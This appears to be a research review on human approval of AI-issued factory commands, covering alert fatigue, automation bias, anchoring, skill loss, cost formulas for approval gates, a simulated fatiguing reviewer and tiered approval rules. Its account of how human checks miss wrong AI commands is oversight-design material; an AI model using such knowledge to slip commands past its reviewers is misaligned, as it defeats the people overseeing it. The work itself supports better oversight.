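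It is unclear whether the percentages apply to approving commands, because finding a tool in a cluttered image is a visual task, while judging a new oven temperature means comparing a number with what one knows about the process. The approval studies fit the pattern, since people blocked least where wrong requests were rarest, but those studies also differ in their participants, tasks and types of error. People also come to trust a reliable system, which gives them a separate reason to accept its mistakes.

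### Would factory supervisors do better?

Factory supervisors have some advantages over Anthropic's testers. They know the equipment, they may have to explain a spoiled batch or an injured colleague, and in most plants they would see far fewer requests an hour than a programmer working with an agent. Their knowledge of the equipment should help most with errors that look odd to an expert, such as an oven temperature no one has ever used for a particular paint.

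Having something at stake probably helps too, though perhaps less than managers hope. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivated searchers miss fewer rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards also improved the detection of rare targets, but how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward. The nurses and mammographers had far more at stake than any tester, but the nurses still responded slowly and the mammographers still missed cancers.

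In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about their AI coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% reported doing it, compared with 43% of the rest. These are self-reports, and other differences between the developers may explain the results. But they don't support the idea that serious consequences make people approve more carefully.

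Several features of factory work could make supervisors worse than the testers at catching bad commands. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas a wrong set-point may differ from the right one by a few degrees and come with a sensible explanation. Shifts last eight or twelve hours and are sometimes at night. Feedback often comes late or not at all. If soft paint shows up in a test the next morning, the supervisor may never learn which approval caused it, and so gets no reminder that approvals can be wrong.

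Because some factors could raise the detection rate and others could lower it, a plant cannot use 13.6% as an estimate of its own rate. It also cannot use HSE's planning figure of one failure in ten, which describes trained operators responding to a signal that something is wrong. Anthropic's testers, who failed more than eight times in ten, had no particular reason to expect trouble. A supervisor at an approval gate is trained like HSE's operators but, on most days, expects trouble no more than the testers did.

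No published study appears to have measured alert fatigue in operators who approve live manufacturing commands. Such a study would have to insert harmless but recognisably wrong requests at random times over whole shifts and vary the number of ordinary requests around them. It would need to run in a simulator or use an interlock to stop the wrong commands from executing. Existing logs could give a rougher answer. At Yokkaichi, weekly counts of rejected proposals and the time spent on each would have shown whether operators were checking as closely at the end of the six months of manual approval as at the start.

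## Why do people accept a wrong command from a reliable system?

A supervisor can approve a wrong command even when rested, with no queue and no alert fatigue. Suppose the paint oven's AI system has sent four requests a day for a year, and all of them turned out well. Then, because of a faulty humidity sensor, it requests 192 °C when 186 °C would be right. The supervisor may approve the request because a year of good results makes checking seem less necessary, and because they saw 192 °C before forming their own view of what the temperature should be.

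Reducing the number of approval requests might prevent a decline like the one among Anthropic's testers, who blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session. It would do little to reduce people's trust in a system that has been reliable, or the influence of seeing the system's answer before forming their own. The evidence on these two causes comes mostly from flight simulators and experiments with members of the public.

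### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency is checking an automatic system too little because it has usually been right. Automation bias is accepting a machine's answer instead of examining the evidence oneself. At the oven, a complacent supervisor never opens the reading from the second humidity sensor. A supervisor with automation bias may have that reading on the screen and still approve the request.

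*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both through attention. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Their attention shifts to the manual tasks because those go wrong as soon as people neglect them, while the automated task usually doesn't. The review found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate complacency.

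Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish automation bias, which is triggered by wrong advice, from complacency, which is revealed when advice is missing. They studied the first failure after a long run of correct operation, the same situation a supervisor of a reliable AI system would face.

An approval gate protects only against wrong requests. If the oven needs a lower temperature and the AI system sends no request, the supervisor has nothing to review. A plant that moves its operators from watching the oven to answering requests could therefore lose a check against such omissions.

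Aviation has a clear example of automation bias. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes research in which pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid that sometimes failed to consider where dangerous weather was heading.

### Steady automation and the attention it gets

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between low and high every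 ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because both groups had the same tasks and session lengths. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference, which fits the explanation based on competing tasks.

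The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so complacency may not require a good record. Perhaps people decide early how much checking a system needs and revise that decision only when its behaviour changes. If so, they could also check a consistently mediocre AI system too little.

The experiment resembles approval by exception more than approval by consent, because the routine could act without anyone's approval. A request for consent at least shows the supervisor the command. However, competing tasks seem to matter most, and nearly every control room has them. A factory supervisor also has months to get used to a system, compared with two hours in the simulator. If the plant then retrains the AI model, the supervisor's trust is based on the record of a version that is no longer running.

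### When it makes sense to defer

Accepting a reliable system's answer can be a reasonable use of evidence. Suppose that each request is simply right or wrong, that the AI system is right 99% of the time, and that the supervisor, judging alone, is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent. The two can disagree in two ways:

- AI right, supervisor wrong: 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099
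- AI wrong, supervisor right: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009

The AI system is therefore right in 11 of every 12 disagreements. A supervisor who wants to be right as often as possible should approve even the commands that look wrong, but then the approval step will not stop any wrong commands.

The odds change when the supervisor has specific knowledge. A supervisor who knows that a fitter replaced a burner nozzle that morning may be right 999 times in 1,000 about how the oven will respond. The same calculation then gives odds of about ten to one that the supervisor is right.

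The result also changes in situations the AI system handles badly. GPT-4o, for instance, was right in only 41% of the exceptions in Xia's tests. At that rate, a supervisor who is right 90% of the time would be right in about 13 of every 14 disagreements. But routine cases make up most of the system's record, so a supervisor who goes by that record would defer on the exceptions too. To judge well when to trust a system, a supervisor therefore needs to know where it is weak, which an overall success rate doesn't show.

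### Pilots who had to give consent

The closest older parallel to an approval gate is a 2001 experiment by Olson and Sarter, in which pilots had to consent to automated proposals for carrying out air traffic control instructions. Each of the eight descents contained a conflict that should have made the pilot object. Pilots often missed the conflict and so let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. Because every descent had a conflict, the tendency to miss rare targets is a poor explanation.

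*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes goal conflicts, in which an instruction contains incompatible aims, from implementation conflicts, in which the automation carries out the instruction in an unsuitable way. Pilots did especially badly on implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

If the paint's recipe set a maximum of 184 °C, a request to heat the oven to 186 °C would create a goal conflict, which the supervisor could find by comparing the two numbers. If the software also slowed the conveyor whenever it raised the temperature, that would create an implementation conflict. Even a careful supervisor would miss the change of speed if the request mentioned only the temperature.

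Olson attributes such misses to how pilots monitor automated aircraft. They check only the few instruments that should confirm what they expect. In some aircraft, for example, choosing a different landing runway in the flight computer deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. Deleting them makes sense if the aircraft will now approach from the opposite direction, but the limits still apply if the new runway is parallel to the old one. A pilot who expects only the runway to change has no reason to look at the limits, and may then miss an altitude that air traffic control has assigned.

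Automation can also leave pilots less aware of the situation when they give consent. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that automatically loaded instructions from air traffic control. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some looked for a fault in the autopilot. A supervisor could similarly approve a request to "raise" the oven to 186 °C without noticing that a colleague had already set it to 188 °C.

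According to research that Olson summarises, people under time pressure use less information, give more weight to the sources that seem most important and tend to stick to one strategy. At an approval gate, the most prominent source is usually the request. Showing a deadline on the screen, though useful, might therefore discourage investigation.

Too much trust in automation does not explain all the misses. Olson (1999) found in his doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automated systems both contributed to poor detection. He explains that pilots could not predict what the automation would do and received too little feedback from it. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less. If so, telling supervisors to be more suspicious would not help much.

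These publications come from one line of research and probably share some of their data, so they should not count as several independent confirmations. Still, the participants were trained pilots doing familiar work, so the results are more relevant to control rooms than those of experiments with the general public. The time pressure of a descent is more like that of a fast production line than that of a furnace whose operator can wait an hour before acting.

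### Judging before seeing the answer

People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring. An approval request normally shows the AI system's answer first, so asking supervisors for their own answer beforehand might prevent anchoring. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, with two experiments in which members of the public judged whether defendants in criminal cases were guilty.

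In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three cases with seven witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement after the rating had disappeared from the screen. The other group gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. Both groups had read the statements before they saw the rating.

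The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements. The AI was wrong in three of the nine. The table shows the main results as percentages of participants.

| Experiment and measure | AI's answer first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| First: own judgement correct when the AI was wrong | 37% | 66% |
| First: own judgement correct in both cases where the AI was right | 63% | 35% |
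| First: correct after confirming or changing the AI's wrong rating | 34% | 43% |
| First: accepted the AI's wrong rating | 20% | 14% |
| Second: correct in all three cases after confirming or changing the AI's wrong ratings | 30% | 31% |
| Second: accepted at least one of the three wrong ratings | 24% | 21% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's wrong answer were much more accurate than people who saw it first, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw it. In the first experiment, the remaining difference of nine percentage points was not statistically significant. The second experiment, in which people rated guilt from 0 to 100, showed the same pattern. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged first gave an average rating of 18, compared with 28 for those who had already seen the AI's wrong answer. Once both groups had seen it, they were about equally accurate.

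Few people simply accepted the wrong rating. In the first experiment, participants could change it to high, medium or low. According to the published counts, 35 of the 76 people who saw the AI's answer first chose "medium", as did 32 of the 74 who judged before seeing it. Many seem to have compromised between the evidence and the AI's answer. The experiment cannot show which button these people would have pressed at a gate that offers only "accept" and "reject".

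In the first experiment, people did better in the two cases where the AI was right if they saw its answer first. The second experiment showed no significant difference in such cases. If the advantage is real, a plant with a very accurate AI system might make more correct decisions overall by showing the answer first, but catch fewer of the errors the gate is meant to stop.

Earlier experiments on the same idea were somewhat more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues recount that Green and Chen found people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's and another after. Buçinca and colleagues found that judging first reduced reliance on wrong AI answers, but did not eliminate it, in a task about the ingredients of meals. On this evidence, a supervisor's first answer is worth recording, but the plant would have to use it, because the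 supervisor may abandon it a moment later.

People may also behave differently in real jobs than in experiments. Agudo and colleagues cite figures on RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk reoffended. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first also covers ratings of low and medium risk, which may have been more accurate. But officials agreed with the tool far more often than participants in the experiments agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

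### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest work while taking away the practice they need to do it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator gets the rest, including faults that nobody foresaw. Operators keep their skill by controlling the process often and seeing the results. Automation removes most of that practice, yet the operator has to take over when the process behaves abnormally and demands more skill than usual.

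Bainbridge asked how a person can tell when a computer's decision is wrong if the plant uses the computer because it makes better decisions than people can. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

Operators can lose a lot of practice when an AI system takes over. Before that happened at the Yokkaichi distillation column, operators adjusted the valves roughly 32 times in an eight-hour shift. An operator who joined afterwards would have learned the column mainly by watching, unless the plant arranged practice on a simulator or during periods of manual control. Experienced staff may still judge the AI's commands well, so good results in the first few years are weak evidence that later operators will judge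 them well too.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents. It cites research in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts relied on AI too much especially in areas slightly outside their expertise, such as an unfamiliar programming language. A factory equivalent might be a paint specialist who covers the moulding machines during a colleague's holiday. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that beginners who start out with AI may never learn the skills needed to supervise it. Because this is a position paper and much of its evidence concerns writing and programming, it makes a similar loss of skill in control rooms plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

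A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. But it also left people less aware of the situation and made performance worse when the automation failed. The harm seemed most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

An approval gate is on the riskier side of that boundary, because the AI system has already selected the action by the time the supervisor sees the request. A system that reported only "humidity is high, and the paint may come out soft" would leave the supervisor to choose the temperature, which would take more work but keep the supervisor in practice. The meta-analysis supports Bainbridge's general point better than her specific claim about skill, because laboratory experiments are too short to show what years without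 practice do to an operator.

### Rejecting good commands

People also neglect useful automation. Parasuraman and Riley call this disuse, and they call excessive reliance on automation misuse. Trust, workload and risk affect which one occurs, but people differ so much that individual behaviour is hard to predict.

Many people resist a machine's advice. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating. They also describe a study in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants that a program was right 68% of the time. After seeing the program's predictions, participants changed their own in only a minority of cases. People who know that a system often errs seem able to resist its advice.

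Research on simulated process plants suggests that people can also adjust their trust as a system's performance changes. In the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated pasteurisation plant and choose between manual and automatic control. The volunteers' trust fell after faults and gradually recovered. They tended to use the automatic controller when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. This is a sensible way to decide, but only if their trust in the controller and their confidence in themselves are both justified. An experienced operator has more reason for self-confidence than a beginner, but may also be slower to admit that the software has improved.

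Plant operators have long overruled optimisers. Refineries and chemical plants commonly use model predictive control, in which software forecasts how the process will respond and adjusts several set-points or valves together. Operators can usually switch it off or narrow the range in which it may move a particular valve. If they narrow the range far enough, the software is still officially running but can hardly change anything, so a record of the hours it was on would understate how often operators overrule it.

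Some of these interventions are correct, for example when a sensor has drifted or the software's model no longer fits the equipment. Operators also intervene when a good command looks strange. An optimiser may lower one temperature now to allow a change in a second temperature half an hour later, and an operator who sees only the first move may stop it. The Yokkaichi operators who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI came close to doing this.

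A supervisor who rejects a command must also decide what to do instead. In a study Olson cites, more than 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. A supervisor who thinks 184 °C would be better may approve 186 °C anyway if entering a different value takes several screens.

Greater suspicion reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful rejections. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates a person's ability to tell good commands from bad ones from that person's general willingness to reject. It measures the ability as:

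d′ = z(detection rate) − z(wrongful rejection rate)

Here, z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose a supervisor rejects 50% of wrong commands and 5% of good ones, which gives a d′ of 0 − (−1.64), or 1.64. If a manager tells the supervisor to be stricter but provides no better information, d′ stays the same. The supervisor can reject about 79% of wrong commands only by also rejecting 20% of good ones.

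If 10 of every 1,000 commands are wrong, the stricter supervisor would catch about eight of them instead of five, but would also reject 198 good commands instead of about 50. To catch more errors without rejecting more good commands, the supervisor needs better evidence or a better understanding of the process.

Supervisors rarely find out when they have wrongly rejected a command, because the command never runs and nobody sees what it would have achieved. Approving a wrong command, by contrast, may produce a batch of soft paint. An operator who rejects a good energy-saving command sees the oven carry on normally, which can easily seem to confirm that the rejection was right.

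## When does a gate lower the total risk?

An approval gate prevents some losses and causes others. A plant can compare the two sides by putting a price on each.

### The break-even formula

A gate pays for itself when:

p × d × L > cost of delay + cost of wrongly rejected commands

Here, p is the chance that a command is wrong, d is the detection rate and L is the loss a wrong command would cause. Both costs on the right are averages per command.

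Suppose that one command in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong command costs $50,000, and holding a command for approval costs $15. Without a gate, wrong commands cost an average of $50 per command issued. Leaving aside wrongful rejections for now, the supervisor has to catch 15/50, or 30%, of the wrong commands for the gate to break even.

The table below shows the result at four detection rates. One of them, 80%, is the industry average for visual inspection according to Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*.

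| Detection rate | Basis for the rate | Loss prevented per command | Result after the $15 delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | Anthropic's software testers | $6.80 | $8.20 lost |
| 30% | Break-even | $15 | $0 |
| 80% | Industrial inspectors | $40 | $25 gained |
| 90% | HSE's planning figure for responses to alarms | $45 | $30 gained |

None of these rates comes from people approving factory commands, so a plant can't just use the rate from the setting most like its own control room.

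Quality control has an earlier, simpler version of this formula. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, describes a rule for incoming parts that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. A factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is higher than the result, the factory inspects every part, and otherwise it inspects none. In the example, the threshold is 15/50,000, or 0.03%. The AI system's error rate of 0.1% is well above that, so under Deming's rule the supervisor would review every command. But the rule assumes that inspection finds every defect. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the threshold rises to about 0.22%, and review costs more than it saves.

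Baudin also points out that the cost of accepting a defect is hard to estimate, because much of it is damage to the company's reputation. A defect costs more the later someone finds it. Soft paint costs the company fairly little if the plant finds it in its own test, but a lot if a customer finds it.

Reviewers can also introduce errors, for instance by changing a correct value. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads bank statements and invoices, allows for this. Its rule, rearranged, is that review is worthwhile if p − r > c/L, where p and r are the chances of an error before and after review, c is the cost of reviewing, and L is the loss from an error. If the reviewer removes a share d of the errors and adds none, r equals p × (1 − d), and the rule becomes p × d × L > c. If the reviewer adds as many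 errors as they remove, r equals p, and review is never worthwhile, however large the loss.

Wrongful rejections can make a gate lose more money than it saves. In a study by See, 82 inspectors examined parts for nuclear weapons and rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the good ones. If supervisors rejected commands at the same rates, and each wrongful rejection cost $100 in lost output, the gate would prevent $42.50 of losses per command, but delay would cost $15 and wrongful rejections about $35. The plant would lose about $7.50 per command even though its supervisors caught 85% of the faulty ones.

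A heavier workload makes the gate harder to justify because each request waits longer. Suppose waiting costs $20 a minute. In the earlier queueing model, a supervisor who receives one request every five minutes answers after 46 seconds on average, which costs about $15 per request. At one request a minute, the average wait is two minutes and the cost is $40. The supervisor would then have to catch 80% of the wrong commands to break even, while reading five times as many requests.

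### How well a plant can know p and d

A plant that wants to remove a gate needs good evidence that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time AI saves, suggests first collecting about 3/q clean audits, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. In the example, with a detection rate of 80%, q is 15/(0.8 × 50,000), or about 1 in 2,700, so the plant would need to audit 8,000 commands in a row without finding an error. This takes 200 hours at 40 commands an hour, but about five and a half years at the paint oven, which gets four requests a day.

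Someone also has to check how each of those commands turned out, because the supervisor may have approved all 8,000 without reading them. As with the 35 days at Yokkaichi, commands issued under similar conditions are weaker evidence than the same number issued under varied conditions. *Counting the Bandages* has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its 140 error-free documents came from only 20 sets of source material.

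To estimate the detection rate, a plant can add known errors to the requests, block them from running, and count how many the supervisor rejects, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. If a supervisor caught 24 of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 61% to 92%. That range is wide, but all of it is above the 30% needed in the example. *Counting the Bandages* cautions that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, perhaps because they are easier to spot than natural ones.

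### Why each added request weakens the rest

The examples so far treat the detection rate as fixed, but it probably falls as requests increase. It seemed to do so among Anthropic's testers. Process-safety engineers have a similar concern about alarms. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* considers nuisance alarms and alarm floods when assessing how much protection an operator's response provides.

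An added request causes its own delay and also takes attention away from the other requests. Suppose a supervisor reviews 20 risky requests a shift, each with a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, and catches 70% of the wrong ones. Over 1,000 shifts, 100 requests are wrong and the supervisor catches 70. Engineers then add 60 routine requests a shift, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. Over 1,000 shifts, only six of these are wrong, and all six would previously have run without review.

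If the extra reading lowers the detection rate to 40%, the supervisor catches about 42 of the 106 wrong commands. The number that reach the machine rises from 36 to about 64, although the supervisor now reviews four times as many requests. The 40% rate is an assumption, but at any detection rate below 66%, adding the requests lets more wrong commands reach the machine.

However, Yan's participants caught no more of the unrequested actions when they had ten requests to review instead of 18, so modest changes in the number of requests may not matter much. The risk is greater when the number grows several times over. In the extreme case, people stop reviewing, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything.

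Sending more requests to a supervisor can add little benefit, even if the supervisor never tires. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) simulated systems that handle clear cases automatically and send doubtful ones to a person, and they found regions where additional review yielded minimal benefit.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued for sending human reviewers only the actions that are uncertain or have a higher impact. A plant that reviews everything may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

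### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the effect with 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. Turan labelled 42 safe and counted the other 83 as dangerous, because a person should either approve or block them. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

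The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many reviews have come before:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here, n is the number of reviews so far and C is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, to a minimum of 20%. Turan varied the threshold to find what share of actions the reviewer should check to let the fewest dangerous ones through.

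| Reviews before tiring | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending 64% of the actions to a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews let 42% of the dangerous actions through, including those never sent, while sending every action let 57% through.

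The formula helps explain this. The reviewer's reliability averages about 65% over 80 actions (64% of the total) and about 48% over all 125. The last 45 reviews still have some value, because even a worn-out reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. But if the added actions are mostly safe, they tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. The result therefore depends on the risk scores as well as on fatigue. If the scores were no better than chance, reviewing everything would catch more dangerous actions in total.

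Turan also compared policies without accounting for fatigue, treating the failure to stop an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a needless request for review. The best policy by this measure was to send almost everything for review. A plant that assumes a fixed detection rate in this calculation could reach the same conclusion and overload its supervisor.

The simulation provides little evidence about real people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that this assumption leads to the finding that reviewing every action is worse than reviewing some. The actions came from coding, one person labelled them, and many were deliberately hard cases, so the 42% and 57% figures do not apply to a factory. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh and never recovers from fatigue during the session, whereas a factory supervisor would often have pauses between requests.

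Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). The simulated expert in that paper improves while warming up and then declines. Dividing the work between the expert and an AI system gave better results than leaving it all to either one. This adds only a little support, because Zhang and colleagues also built the decline into their model.

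### Large losses and weak gates

A weak gate can still save money if the possible loss is large enough. If a wrong command in the first example cost $5 million, the supervisor would need to catch only 0.3% of the wrong commands to cover the $15 delay. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the gate would prevent an average of $680 in losses per command. Anthropic similarly recommends that people using its product review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite its testers' poor results.

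However, that gate would let through 86.4% of the wrong commands, with an average loss of $4,320 per command. An interlock that blocked 90% of them would prevent an average loss of $4,500 per command. The break-even formula only compares having a gate with having none, so a gate that passes the test can still be a poor main protection. A large possible loss is also a reason to review only the commands that could cause it, because adding routine commands to the queue would weaken the review of the dangerous ones.

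### Records and learning

A gate also produces a record of who decided what, and people can learn from it. Turan suggests using the log of approvals and rejections to adjust the threshold and propose new rules.

These benefits belong on the left side of the formula. In the first example, a gate that catches 13.6% of wrong commands loses $8.20 per command, so it is worth keeping only if the record and the learning are worth more than that. This is plausible for the first few hundred commands but much less plausible for the 50,000th, so learning is a better argument for a trial period than for a permanent gate.

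The log's value as training data also depends on how well supervisors review the commands. If a supervisor approves 86% of the wrong commands, a model trained on the log will learn to treat most of them as right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how often an operator overrides the machine with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing its commands.

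A record of approvals given without real checking can make matters worse by making a bad system seem trustworthy. *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024) quotes Ben Green's warning that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them.

### Protections that engineers relax

Engineers may widen a limit or put off installing a second sensor because a person will check every command anyway. Suppose this doubles the share of wrong commands in the first example to 2 in 1,000. With a detection rate of 30%, the wrong commands that get through would cost an average of $70 per command, and the delay would add $15, for a total of $85. The plant lost only $50 per command without a gate. To break even, the supervisor would now have to catch 65% of the wrong commands instead of 30%.

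Nobody appears to have measured how often engineers do this when a factory adds an approval gate. One reason not to do it is that HSE applies stricter standards when a company claims that an operator's response greatly reduces risk.

In a presentation on risk analysis, HSE (2016) noted that an operator with other demands on their time is not an independent layer of protection. Most supervisors at an approval gate have other work to do, so a plant should set its limits and interlocks as if nobody were reviewing the commands.

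### When the wait causes the accident

The $15 cost of delay in the example is an average, which can obscure a rare command that cannot wait. Suppose one command in 1,000 is the right response to an emergency, and holding it for approval makes it too late to prevent a $50,000 loss. This raises the average cost of delay from $15 to $65 per command. Even a perfect supervisor would prevent only $50 of losses per command, so the gate would cost more than it saves at any detection rate.

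Manual control was too slow during the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Shunt reactors, which are coils that lower grid voltage, could have helped as the voltage rose, but some were off because the voltage had been low a few minutes earlier. Power Magazine, a trade publication, reports that reconnecting them required manual decisions and more time than the operators had. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* also describes the manual switching as far too late given how fast events moved.

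Slow switching was only part of the cause. In its final report, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, the expert panel blames a combination of many factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and power plants disconnecting. The operators also had to work out for themselves what to do. An approval request would have saved them that step, but they would still have needed time to notice the request, read it and respond.

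## How can commands be sorted into approval tiers?

Requiring approval for every command takes up the supervisor's attention with harmless requests and delays the few urgent ones. Tiered approval addresses both problems by setting rules in advance for how much human review each class of command gets.

AI agents that do office and programming work already use approval tiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers. The agent carries out and logs low-risk actions, tells the user about medium-risk ones without waiting for an answer, and stops for approval before high-risk ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar division but treats the right number of approval prompts as an open research question. These schemes suit software because its state usually doesn't change while an action awaits approval. A factory keeps running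 in the meantime, so its tiers also have to account for how long a command can wait and what happens if nobody answers.

### The criteria

The first criterion is severity, the worst outcome that could realistically follow from a wrong command. The most likely outcome is a poor guide, because most wrong commands waste only a few parts.

Engineers then ask whether anyone can undo the command. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) contrasts restarting a software service, which another restart can often fix, with changing its passwords, which may lock out the people who would have to repair the damage. In a factory, engineers need to ask this separately about the machine setting and the product. A supervisor can return an oven to 180 °C in a few minutes but cannot restore panels that have already burned.

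The time available determines whether a person can review a command at all. If the deadline is too short for review, a dangerous command should stay in its tier, and something other than human approval has to provide the protection.

The further a command moves a setting beyond proven operating limits, the less predictable the result is. Results are fairly predictable for a setting that has already produced thousands of good parts, but even a setting just outside the tested range may work perfectly or fail immediately.

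Finally, a change to the control program belongs in a higher tier than a change to a value. Kersting and Benndorf cite a system based on GPT-4o whose PLC programs passed formal verification in 68% of easy tasks and 42.3% of medium ones. Newer models probably do better, but loading a program can also have side effects. In their demonstration, the engineer chose to erase the PLC's stored states while loading the new program, whereas changing a temperature doesn't erase them.

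A command should go in the highest tier that any one of these criteria requires. Averaging the scores would be a mistake because switching off a guard, which is quick to reverse and changes only one value, could then seem fairly mild.

The same command can also need different tiers at different times. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* gives the example of stopping a machine, which may do no harm during a planned changeover but can cause heavy losses when process timing is critical. The rules therefore have to specify the production state as well as the command. Risk scores computed at run time can raise a command's tier, but the written rules set the minimum.

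### An injection moulding line

An injection moulding machine melts plastic in a heated barrel, injects it into a closed steel mould, holds it under pressure while it cools, and then opens the mould to eject the part. Suppose one cycle takes 30 seconds and the standard settings are a barrel temperature of 230 °C, a holding pressure of 500 bar and a cooling time of 15 seconds. All numbers for this machine are illustrative.

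Before the AI system can change any setting without human approval, engineers need to establish a pre-approved range for each one. They make parts at different temperatures, measure the parts and find that they are good from 222 to 238 °C. The temperature sensor may be wrong by up to 2 °C, so the approved range is 224 to 236 °C. Similar trials give ranges of 460 to 540 bar for pressure and 13 to 17 seconds for time.

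Engineers should test settings in combination as well as alone, because a high temperature and a short cooling time might each be fine alone but produce warped parts together. For three settings, that means making parts at all eight (2³) combinations of their minimums and maximums. Ten settings would have 1,024 combinations, so a plant that wants to test them all has to limit how many settings the AI system can change.

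The line uses these tiers:

- Tier 1: the command runs at once if it is inside the approved range and step size, and the software logs it.
- Tier 2: the command runs after a short wait unless the supervisor stops it.
- Tier 3: the command runs only if one person approves it.
- Tier 4: the command needs two people, or a planned change that engineers review and test in advance.
- Closed: the AI system can never issue the command.

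| Command | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen cooling from 15 to 15.5 s | 1 | Tested range, costs half a second a cycle, easy to reverse |
| Raise the barrel from 230 to 232 °C | 1 | Tested range, slow effect, small step |
| Raise holding pressure from 500 to 530 bar | 2, with a 60 s wait | Tested range, but three times the normal 10-bar step, and a mistake could spoil several parts |
| Pause after this cycle because a camera shows faulty parts | 2, with a 30 s wait | Each extra cycle makes one more faulty part, but a pause leaves plastic in the hot barrel |
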